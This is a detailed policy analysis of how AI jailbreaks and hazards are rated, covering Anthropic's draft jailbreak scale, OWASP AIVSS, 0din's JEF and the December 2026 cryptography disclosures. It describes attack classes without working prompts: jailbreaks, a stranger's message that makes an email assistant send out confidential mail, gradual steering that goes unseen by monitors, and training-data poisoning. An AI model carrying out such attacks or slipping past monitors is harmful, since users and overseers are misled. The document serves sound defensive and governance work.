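Discoverability is the most awkward of the four axes because the people involved in disclosure can change the score themselves. The same technique against the same model scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and receives the maximum score if someone posts it online.

There is a good argument for this, since a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website is more urgent than one that a single researcher knows about. A developer with several to fix should usually start with the public one. But this choice makes CJS partly a measure of risk, despite the word "severity" in its name. The CVSS base score avoids the issue by assuming that the attacker has already found the flaw.

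The axis gives finders a reason to publish early. The jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 elsewhere gets a higher total as soon as its finder posts it, and may reach a higher level. A researcher whose reputation depends on serious findings would then gain by making everyone less safe. A bounty that paid by CJS level would strengthen that incentive.

Anthropic's reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks avoids that mistake because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, it is unpaid. But public credit is then the main reward, and a researcher who waits to coordinate publication may get credit for a Medium finding that would have been rated High if they had published without waiting.

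Developers have the opposite incentive. A non-disclosure agreement keeps the CJS rating down without fixing anything, and an agreement with no end date can keep it down indefinitely. In software, by contrast, the prospect of publication after 90 days puts pressure on the maker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already complain that AI developers alone decide when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a report. A low rating would give slow developers another excuse to delay.

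Keeping a technique confidential also protects less than the score implies, because other people may find it independently. FAR.AI built some of its working jailbreaks from public material that takes about fifteen minutes to find. The draft is unclear about how to score a simple technique that somebody reported privately, because it gives full marks to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. It would be safer to base the score on how long a stranger would need to find the technique, even if the reporter keeps it confidential.

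One remedy is to remove discoverability from the total and publish it separately, as CVSS version 4.0 does by keeping exploit maturity apart from the base metrics. Another is to assign two levels from the start, such as "CJS-2 while confidential, CJS-3 if public". Finders would then gain nothing by leaking, since the higher level would already be on record. Governments would know how much more severe the jailbreak would be if it became public, and developers could not use secrecy to make a serious jailbreak look minor.

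### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

These correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Anthropic worked on that draft with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all Forum members, so the proposal probably continues the same work. Discoverability is absent from Ferreira's short description, but that is not enough to show that the Forum dropped it. If it did, publishing a technique would no longer raise its rating, and much of the problem with incentives would disappear.

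The clearer change is that an industry body now owns the scale. It has a better chance than a single company of getting competitors to use the same levels, especially as its members include OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But Forum membership does not commit a company to rating its jailbreaks this way. No member is known to have promised to do so, and no public ratings are known under the Forum's proposal, which was less than a month old at the beginning of December.

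Anthropic seems to have used its own draft scale at least once. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", and the same page links to the July draft, so "critical" presumably means CJS-4. This finding is compatible with any number of High jailbreaks, and how reassuring it is depends on how hard the testers tried. But it shows that a developer could report on its safeguards in one sentence without describing a technique. The sentence would be much more useful if Anthropic added the highest level that testers did find, and if other companies reported theirs on the same scale.

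### What critics have objected to

Resilient Cyber published the most detailed critique of the four criteria, based on their June version. It calls them a solid foundation, but its main objection is that they don't account for where the model is running. An assessor would need to know which systems and data the model can reach and what it can do without a person's approval. The July draft did not add an axis for these factors.

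The objection applies to companies that build products on a model, but less to the dispute that prompted the scale. Anthropic and the government were arguing about a model that anyone could use for almost anything, so there was no single setting to rate. Companies could still start from a general level and adjust it for their own products, though few organisations do this with CVSS.

Resilient Cyber also warns that officials may attach rigid rules to the levels. It reports that CISA directive BOD 26-04 has formally replaced patching deadlines based on CVSS with the SSVC decision tree. A jailbreak scale that starts as a single label could repeat the mistake of tying rules to one score, particularly since officials were considering using such a framework to decide when to intervene.

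The other complaint is about who owns the scale. Companies that rate jailbreaks of their own models on a scale they wrote will have trouble convincing anyone that a low rating is honest. The Forum's involvement does not solve this, because its members are the developers being assessed. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership and suggests OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader AI scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the suggestion, but the developers' conflict of interest is real. There is also a real danger that every developer and regulator will invent a different scale.

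Anthropic has not published a point-by-point reply. It presents the scale as an early draft and has asked academics, companies, civil society and governments for criticism, so it may change the parts critics dislike.

### Would two assessors choose the same level?

Nobody has published a test of this for either Anthropic's draft or the Forum's proposal. The nearest evidence comes from the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues, in which users often contradicted their own earlier ratings. CJS has fewer questions, which should help, but some are harder to answer. A CVSS analyst can usually work from a description, while someone assessing capability gain has to know what every other widely available tool can do at the time, and preferably test it. Ease of weaponization may look different to someone who prompts models professionally, and rating discoverability partly depends on guessing what other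 people will find.

How a finder describes a jailbreak could also influence its severity level. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines how language models judge severity from bug-bounty reports, and cites a flaw that the bounty platform Huntr scored at 8.1 and the NVD at 3.5. It warns that negotiated scores can reflect the finder's account of the danger. It also points out that no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree about the same report. Without that data, if an automated rater matches the official score half the time, nobody can tell which mismatches are its mistakes and which are cases where competent people would also disagree.

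Low scores in that study often depend on facts missing from the report, such as whether an attacker could reach the flawed code from outside. For a jailbreak, the equivalent fact is whether another model can produce the same output, which the person who found the jailbreak has little reason to check. An assessor who relies only on the report will therefore tend to rate the jailbreak too high. A developer that runs its own comparison, however, has an incentive to choose a comparison that lowers the rating.

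*Narratives Mislead* suggests collecting several independent ratings of each report, with reasons, so that researchers can check whether a score falls within the defensible range. The same method would suit CJS. A first trial would need only a few dozen jailbreaks that developers have already blocked, with assessors from at least two companies and some from outside the industry. The assessors would need access to the same models on the same day, because otherwise a change in the baseline could be mistaken for disagreement between them. They should also record all four scores, since people can reach the same total for opposite reasons.

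## Do the existing AI scales give comparable answers?

The published AI scales mostly do not give comparable answers. They agree fairly well about ordinary security failures such as stolen data, but they often disagree about problems specific to AI. They also use the same few words for different kinds of things, so one company may use "critical" to describe a jailbreak while another uses it to describe a whole model.

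Several scales rate flaws. OWASP maintains the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. 0din, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, scores them with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. Microsoft and Red Hat each publish a table for grading flaws in their own AI products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead rate a model's capabilities, while MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm that has already happened.

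| Scale | What it rates | Who rates | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | A flaw in a particular AI agent | Usually the organisation that runs the agent | The flaw's CVSS score, ten traits of the agent, known exploits, defences | 0 to 10, with the CVSS severity bands |
| JEF | A jailbreak technique | 0din | How many developers, models and subjects it affects, and the quality of the output | 0 to 10 |
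| Microsoft's table | A flaw in a Microsoft AI system | Microsoft | The effect on security, whether a victim has to do something, how sensitive the data are | Critical, Important, Moderate or Low |
| Red Hat's table | A flaw in an AI model that Red Hat supplies | Red Hat | Much the same, without the sensitivity of the data | Critical, Important, Moderate or Low |
| Capability levels | A whole model | Its developer | Dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology | A level for each field |
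| MIT's tracker | A reported incident | A language model | Harm in 13 categories | One of five levels in each category |

### How AIVSS works

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. The system is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in software that can act on its own. A database flaw in a reporting tool is dangerous, but an agent with that flaw could read the records, work out what they mean and email them to a competitor.

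The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS version 4.0 base score, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, without setting off any monitoring. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage limited. The traits score much higher:

| Trait | Score | OWASP's reason |
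|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0.5 | The attack needs a continuing conversation |
| Controls outside tools | 0 | Tools play no part |
| Takes instructions in ordinary language | 1 | The whole attack consists of language |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | 1 | It draws on the whole conversation |
| Behaves unpredictably | 1 | Its responses vary widely |
| Is hard to inspect | 1 | Monitors cannot see its goal drifting |
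| Remembers earlier sessions | 1 | The attacker can build on previous conversations |
| Changes identity or role | 0 | It does not |
| Works with other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Modifies itself | 1 | It updates its own goal |

The total is 6.5. Two formulas turn it into a score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (trait total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 and 1, which give:

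1. Gap between the CVSS score and the maximum = 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
2. Uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
3. AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High. When most of the score is uplift, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because fixing the flaw alone would achieve little. OWASP could not have drawn this useful advice from a CVSS score.

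But the result depends heavily on the last two inputs. The same flaw scores 4.7 if no exploit is known or if the defences are strong, and 3.1 if both are true. An assessor can therefore rate it High, Medium or Low without changing anything about the flaw or the agent's traits.

AIVSS also compresses scores towards the top of its range. For an agent with a trait total of 6.5 and the default settings, the formula simplifies to 6.3 + 0.37 × CVSS, so any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated at least High. A flaw that does no damage, with a CVSS score of 0, would get 6.3, because AIVSS has nothing like the stop rule in Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

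AIVSS places all ten of OWASP's worked examples in the top two severity categories. It rates seven Critical and three High, whereas CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so a high average is not surprising, but one is only a defect that leaves gaps in an agent's logs. Its score rises from 5.3 under CVSS to 8.3 under AIVSS, partly because OWASP counts the missing logs twice, once as damage in the CVSS score and again as a trait that makes the agent hard to inspect.

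OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent. It calls the 0.67 value for strong defences provisional until organisations report how well their defences work. But scorers don't have to publish the inputs, so a reader who sees only "7.1" cannot tell whether it describes a serious flaw in a simple agent or a trivial flaw in a powerful one.

### What makes one jailbreak worse than another?

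0din calculates its score from four fractions:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × Q)

V is the share of AI developers whose models the jailbreak works on, and M is the share of individual models it works on. S is the share of subjects it works on, and 0din sets S to zero if the technique does not carry over between subjects. Q is the average quality of the output.

0din has five standard tests. Four concern illegal drugs or chemical and biological weapons, and the fifth checks whether the model will reproduce the opening of a Harry Potter novel word for word. The formula gives no extra weight to more dangerous subjects, so the Harry Potter test counts as much as a test about a nerve agent.

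Suppose a jailbreak is tested on fifteen models from six developers and gets flawless instructions for one weapon from just one model. Its score is 10 × (0.25 ÷ 6 + 0.15 ÷ 15 + 0 + 0.3), or 3.5. Another jailbreak works on every model and every subject, but its output is only half the possible quality. It scores 8.5. This ranking makes sense for a bounty programme, since a general technique gives every developer something to fix, but a government worried about weapons would want the opposite order.

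JEF and CJS can even move in opposite directions. A jailbreak's JEF score rises if it works on more companies' models, but its CJS level could fall if assessors count those other jailbroken models as tools that attackers already have. 0din has only a crude baseline, which requires a technique to work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because 0din considers their models too likely to break content rules. 0din's standard tests also couldn't have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, since none of them involves a cyberattack.

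### Three flaws in one email assistant

The other flaw scales give different ratings to an imaginary email assistant with a trait total of 6.5 and OWASP's default settings. Apart from OWASP's own 7.1, the ratings below are the author's illustrations of the published rules, and none of these organisations has issued them. Microsoft and Red Hat apply their tables only to their own products.

| Flaw | AIVSS | Microsoft | Red Hat |
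|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message makes the assistant send him another user's confidential mail, and nobody has to click anything | 9.5, Critical (from a CVSS score of 8.7) | Critical | Critical |
| An attacker gradually steers the assistant into giving inaccurate answers | 7.1, High | No security rating | Probably no security rating |
| An attacker tampers with the training data, so that the assistant misleads all its users | High or Critical, if the CVSS score is at least 1.8 | Critical | Low |

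The scales agree on the stolen mail because software companies have long treated data theft that requires no action by the victim as the worst case. This agreement is a little fragile, because Red Hat's definition of Critical covers reading other users' data, but its definition of Moderate covers stealing other users' data "from the model", and an analyst could argue for either rating.

OWASP rates the steered assistant High, while Microsoft and Red Hat may not rate it at all. Microsoft treats manipulated output as a content issue, under separate principles. Red Hat does not count unexpected behaviour as a vulnerability if it leaves confidentiality, integrity and availability intact and falls outside the intent and scope in the model card. Cattell and colleagues wanted the same mismatch with a model's documented purpose to count as a reportable flaw. Red Hat's analysts might decide that inaccurate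 answers harm integrity, but none of the company's four severity levels describes such a case.

The ratings differ most for the tampered training data. Microsoft rates this Critical if the model makes decisions about other people or shows them its output, and Low if only the attacker sees the result. Red Hat rates data poisoning through fine-tuning (further training) as Low. It may be assuming that the customer retrains a private copy, so the damage stays local. If so, both ratings are sensible, but a reader who saw only "Critical" and "Low" would think one company was badly wrong.

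Ratings can also diverge later. Red Hat does not change a rating when somebody releases an exploit, but the steered assistant's AIVSS score would rise from 4.7 to 7.1 as soon as a proof of concept appeared.

### Is "Critical" at OpenAI worse than "critical" at Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have used "critical" for different things. OpenAI applies it to what a model can do, and rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic applied it to ways around a model's safeguards when it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1. A model could have Critical abilities and no critical jailbreak, or the reverse, so we can't tell from these two statements which company's model is more dangerous.

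Comparing capability with capability is also hard. These levels come from policies in which developers explain how they will identify and limit severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies in August 2025. The policies of that time set quite different tests for cyberattacks:

- OpenAI rated a model High if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
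- Google DeepMind set its threshold at significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their cost by an order of magnitude or more.
- Anthropic had formal thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but for cyberattacks it promised only to keep assessing its models.

A model that made attacks ten times cheaper without automating any of them from start to finish would cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not necessarily OpenAI's. Even if two companies worded their thresholds identically, they could test for them differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of human control or cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

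These differences matter more now that laws refer to the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the policies against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Such a review can show which company makes firmer commitments, but it cannot convert one company's High into a level on another's scale, because that requires testing the models.

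An outside tester who gives every model the same task avoids much of the problem. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. In AISI's view, this supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the test was easier than an attack on a closely watched company. But anyone could still compare another developer's model with Astra by its results on that network, whatever that developer calls its risk levels.

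### Rating harm after it happens

MIT's tracker draws on reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from Negligible to Catastrophic in 13 categories. Ten of the categories come from a list by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. A company called Arcola AI built and runs the language-model system that does the rating.

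This scale cannot replace a capability rating, because it measures only reported harm. An incident with no reported harm of a given type is rated Negligible in that category. AISI's July incident would probably rate low in most of the 13 categories because the maintainer refused the malicious code, even though the incident was alarming evidence about what the model might do next time. The tracker also misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses, and the database depends on voluntary reports.

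MIT reports that its system agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the detailed article is not out yet. If two experts chose the same level only 60% of the time, matching that rate would not be very reassuring. An expert will also normally agree with a consensus more often than with one colleague, because a consensus smooths out individual errors. A system that agrees with the consensus only as often as two experts agree with each other is therefore probably somewhat worse than a typical expert.

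Even so, MIT has at least compared its ratings with other people's. OWASP could start a similar check with little effort by giving new assessors the scenarios from its ten worked examples without the answers. The CVSS surveys suggest that these assessors would disagree fairly often, and AIVSS adds ten judgments to those CVSS requires.

### Hazard levels set by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy paper from November 2026 that names no author, says that AI has no common standard of measurement and that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies instead set common hazard levels within six months and test them against real incidents. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control,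 and each would come with required safeguards. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the level.

The paper uses two templates, the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The nuclear comparison is weaker because officials can categorise a site largely by measuring how much radioactive material it holds, and AI has no similar quantity. Anyone can also copy an AI model whose weights are public, whereas a nuclear site stays in one place.

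Six months also looks optimistic. In June the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a different federal proposal for relying on measurements that do not yet exist, and expected developing them to take several years. Under that proposal, the government would have developed the methods later, together with the companies it was measuring. The November paper gives the job to agencies with their own expertise in weapons and disease, which should make the results more independent but would not speed up the research.

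### One scale or several?

A single scale would be easiest for ministers and the public. They have to decide which warning deserves attention first, and most will never learn the difference between an AIVSS score and a CJS level. Separate scales also let companies choose the one that makes their products look safest.

But a general scale requires comparisons that nobody can make well, such as whether a week-long power cut is worse than a small outbreak of disease. Few experts know both fields well enough to compare them. The evidence also changes at different speeds in different fields. A new scanner can lower the capability gain from a cyber jailbreak overnight, but it has no effect on the gain from a biological one. MIT avoids the problem by publishing a separate rating for each category of harm and no total.

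Biosafety levels suggest a better compromise. A biosafety level is mainly a set of laboratory precautions, so two very different microbes can both need level 3. AI hazard levels could work the same way. Specialists in each field would write their own tests, but each level would require broadly similar protection in every field, such as a certain standard of security for the model's weights and access limited to users whose identity the developer has checked. Officials could then compare how much protection two models need without deciding which catastrophe would be worse. Some precautions would still differ, since patching software helps against cyberattacks but not pathogens.

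Each rating would also have to state what it rates. "Cyber capability, level 3" and "cyber jailbreak, level 3" should be separate entries, because the first calls for limiting access to a model and the second for repairing its safeguards. Organisations can still use AIVSS, JEF and the companies' tables to prioritise their own work, where a score needs to be consistent only with the others on the same list.

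Cybersecurity is the obvious place for the agencies to begin publishing scores, since testers already have simulated networks and can give models from several companies the same task. Scores for loss of control would have to wait for better tests, because publishing one now would make that risk look as well understood as the others.

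## Can a score be believed when the evidence is withheld?

Outsiders can usually check a software severity score eventually. Once the patch and the technical details are public, anyone can redo the ratings and object, as curl's developers did to one of CISA's scores. But a developer that rates an AI hazard may never release its evidence, because a record of a model carrying out an attack can itself be a usable attack, and no patch for the capability would make publication safe. Readers then have to trust the developer, or a government, about how serious the danger is.

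### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Websites, banking apps and software updates depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and lets a recipient check who signed a message. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve with a practical amount of computing. Most systems use one of two families, RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST has standardised replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different problems.

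On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA warned in a separate notice that the discoveries, alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing, were "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

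Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they explained that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and did not estimate what an attack would cost. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

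The most persuasive part of the statement is that the companies are moving their own computers to post-quantum cryptography sooner, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This is expensive and disruptive, so it is better evidence that they take the problem seriously than strong wording would be.

The government had known for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their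 statement.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence in the field.

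The case for a pause is that nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist. The disagreement is largely about whether an adversary is more likely to steal a discovery or to make it independently. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and models with published weights have recently trailed the best ones by less than a year. Britain's target for finishing the most important migration work is the start of 2031. That gives an adversary plenty of time to find something similar, which favours Goldwasser's position. The long wait also gives the companies a reason to guard what they have already found, since stealing it would be faster than rediscovering it.

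### What would a severity level have added?

Outside experts spent the week guessing what the NSA's notice meant. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, noted that people's interpretations ranged from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine".

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, drew the most specific conclusion, that the 256-bit elliptic curves common on the web were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He maintains widely used cryptographic software, and he based this inference on the NSA telling organisations to look for curves other than two large ones. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusts Valsorda's judgment but doubts this inference, because the NSA's older guidance had already specified one of the large curves, so its advice might have been the same without any new attack.

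*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other readings. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one common 256-bit curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Soghoian worries that the panic will cause a hasty migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

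None of the existing scales would have settled this. Cyber Jailbreak Severity covers only jailbreaks, and OpenAI's "Critical" describes a whole model. CVSS comes closest, but it would have left out the main point, which is how much computing the attack needs. If the weakness let a stranger read and forge messages over a network but not shut anything down, the version 3.1 base score would be 9.1 with attack complexity rated Low and 7.4 with it rated High. An attack that needs a billion dollars' worth of computers could get the same score as one that runs on a laptop.

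Two short ratings, one for how bad the effects would be and one for how soon anyone could cause them, would have been more useful than a single rating. "Critical if used, not usable today" is consistent with both of the government's phrases and would have avoided the apparent contradiction between them, though an administrator would still not have known which systems to fix first.

Cryptographers also have a unit for this, called bits of security. An algorithm with *n* bits of security takes about 2ⁿ steps to break, and a 256-bit elliptic curve is supposed to have about 128. A cryptographer might call the curve "broken" whether an attack reduced this to 100 bits or to 60. The 100-bit attack would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times fewer steps than the best known one, but still too many for anyone to carry out. A government or a large company could carry out the 60-bit attack.

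The companies could have published a rough range, such as "between 90 and 110 bits left", without describing the method. Defenders would have learned much more from that than from "significant" or "not immediate", but rivals would also have learned how much they could gain from a search.

### An attack that anyone could check

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery very differently. On 28 July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was evaluating as a possible post-quantum standard. The attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model's research took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

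Outsiders can check Anthropic's attack on HAWK without taking the company's word for it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so the discoverer can hand over the code and anyone can see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Anthropic's other result that day was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Green considers this harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof of the speed-up, a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem being proved is the right one.

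Anthropic could safely publish its attack on HAWK because no production system used it. If the December weaknesses affect cryptography that protects much of the internet, publishing the method would expose everyone who had not yet migrated. The July publication makes the later claim somewhat more believable, because it shows that the company had already produced one real attack.

### Ways to check a closed claim

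The simplest way to make such a score believable is to let a government institute or an outside evaluator examine the evidence. The three US agencies did something like this in December, when they assessed the threat in consultation with the companies, but they did not say whether they had reproduced the results. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network is a better example, because AISI described the task, reported how often the model succeeded and gave its view of OpenAI's rating.

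The NSA is also an awkward reviewer of cryptography, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These secret reviews may well make people safer, but they don't help anyone judge a published score. A reviewer should at least say whether it saw all the evidence, whether it reproduced the result, and which severity level it would have chosen.

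Tiered access gives the full evidence to a few people, a briefing to more, and a summary to everyone else. Cloudflare's middle-tier briefing allowed Prince to tell the public that the matter was urgent. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use tiers for a model's abilities, releasing Astra broadly but limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. One drawback is that OpenAI chooses the testers who are best placed to dispute its rating.

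People inside a tier may also be reluctant to disagree. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they speak out. A better agreement would let each of them publish a one-line verdict, such as "the rating is too high", without giving reasons.

A release date lets the public check the evidence later. Project Zero's 90-day deadline does this for software flaws. A company that knows its evidence will come out has less reason to exaggerate or play down a danger. Anthropic and OpenAI set no release date in December. Choosing one is harder for cryptography because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so publication could still do harm after everyone has migrated. The companies could still name a year and let an independent panel postpone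 the release.

A cryptographic commitment proves that a document existed on a certain date without revealing what it contains. It relies on a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of letters and digits. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document. The procedure has four steps:

1. The discoverer writes down the finding and adds a long random number.
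2. A program calculates the hash of the whole text.
3. The discoverer publishes the hash.
4. When it is safe, the discoverer publishes the text and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the hash to see whether it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider could hash sentences such as "the flaw is in P-256" until one matched.

Anthropic used commitments in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company published hashes of some of its reports and exploits. It promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

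A commitment does not prove that the document is true, or even that it describes a flaw, because a hash of unrelated text looks the same as a hash of a serious exploit. The discoverer could publish a hundred hashes and later open only the ones that turned out well, or open none. To prevent this, the discoverer needs to number the commitments and set a deadline for opening each one, so that readers can count those that stay closed. Including a severity rating in the hashed text would also help, because readers could later check whether the company changed its rating once the public was watching.

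A demonstration can prove some claims that a hash cannot. If a company says it can forge signatures, an outsider can create a new key and ask the company to forge a signature for it. A valid forgery proves the ability without revealing the method. If, as VandeHei reports, the companies had not broken encryption, this test would not have worked at full scale in December.

A zero-knowledge proof can cover such cases because it convinces a reader that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. In 2026, Google used one to support a claim about how small a quantum computer could break elliptic curves, and kept the design secret to prevent misuse. Bischoff judges in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy backfired. The security company Trail of Bits also found bugs in Google's proof program that let someone "prove" a better result than they really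 had. So readers still have to trust the software that produces and checks the proof.

### Does a high rating attract attackers?

A warning can help an attacker by showing that something is possible or by narrowing down where to look, and the December announcements did some of both.

| What the companies and agencies revealed | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|
| AI models had helped to find real weaknesses | A search can succeed, and AI is a good tool for it |
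| Two companies had found weaknesses separately | Success probably does not depend on one person's brilliant idea |
| The post-quantum standards were unaffected | Where not to bother looking |
| Which algorithms to find and replace | Where to look first, if Valsorda is right |
| The threat was significant but not immediate | The reward is large, but an attack still needs work |

The severity wording revealed the least. Valsorda based his inference on the advice about what to replace, which was also the most useful part for defenders. Of the details the agencies withheld, attackers most need the method, but defenders could have made good use of the cost and the amount of security lost.

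No published study seems to isolate the effect of a severity rating on attackers. Attackers use high-scoring flaws more often than low-scoring ones, but a flaw that gives a stranger control over a network is attractive whatever its score. A cleaner test would compare flaws scored just below and just above 7.0, where the label changes from Medium to High but the flaws are similar. If attacks rose sharply at 7.0, the label would be a likely cause, although researchers would have to allow for defenders patching the High flaws sooner.

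The best direct evidence for an attention hazard, the danger of merely pointing out a harmful possibility, comes from terrorism. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a biological weapons programme but never produced a working weapon.

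This is one case, and the warnings that impressed al-Zawahiri were about ease as well as severity. Calling an attack dangerous and easy is much more likely to encourage someone to try it than calling it dangerous alone. A public rating for AI hazards should therefore reveal less about how little skill an attack needs than about how much damage it could do. Anthropic's jailbreak scale rates both, and a developer could publish the overall level and share the ease-of-weaponization score only with governments and other developers.

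The effect also depends on what attackers already know. A rating for a weakness nobody was looking at could do more harm than one for a leading company's newest model, which spies would already expect to be worth stealing.

### The colour-coded terror alerts

The US government has published danger levels without details before. From March 2002 it rated the threat of terrorism by colour, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). It usually gave little explanation, because the evidence was secret. The national level never fell below yellow and rose to orange several times. Officials used red only for flights from Britain, during a bomb plot in August 2006.

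Most people could not act on a change from yellow to orange, because officials asked them to be vigilant at both levels. They also could not check the reasons for the change. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had urged him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether politics was involved. The level stayed the same, but if he had agreed, the public could not have known whether the reason was a threat or politics.

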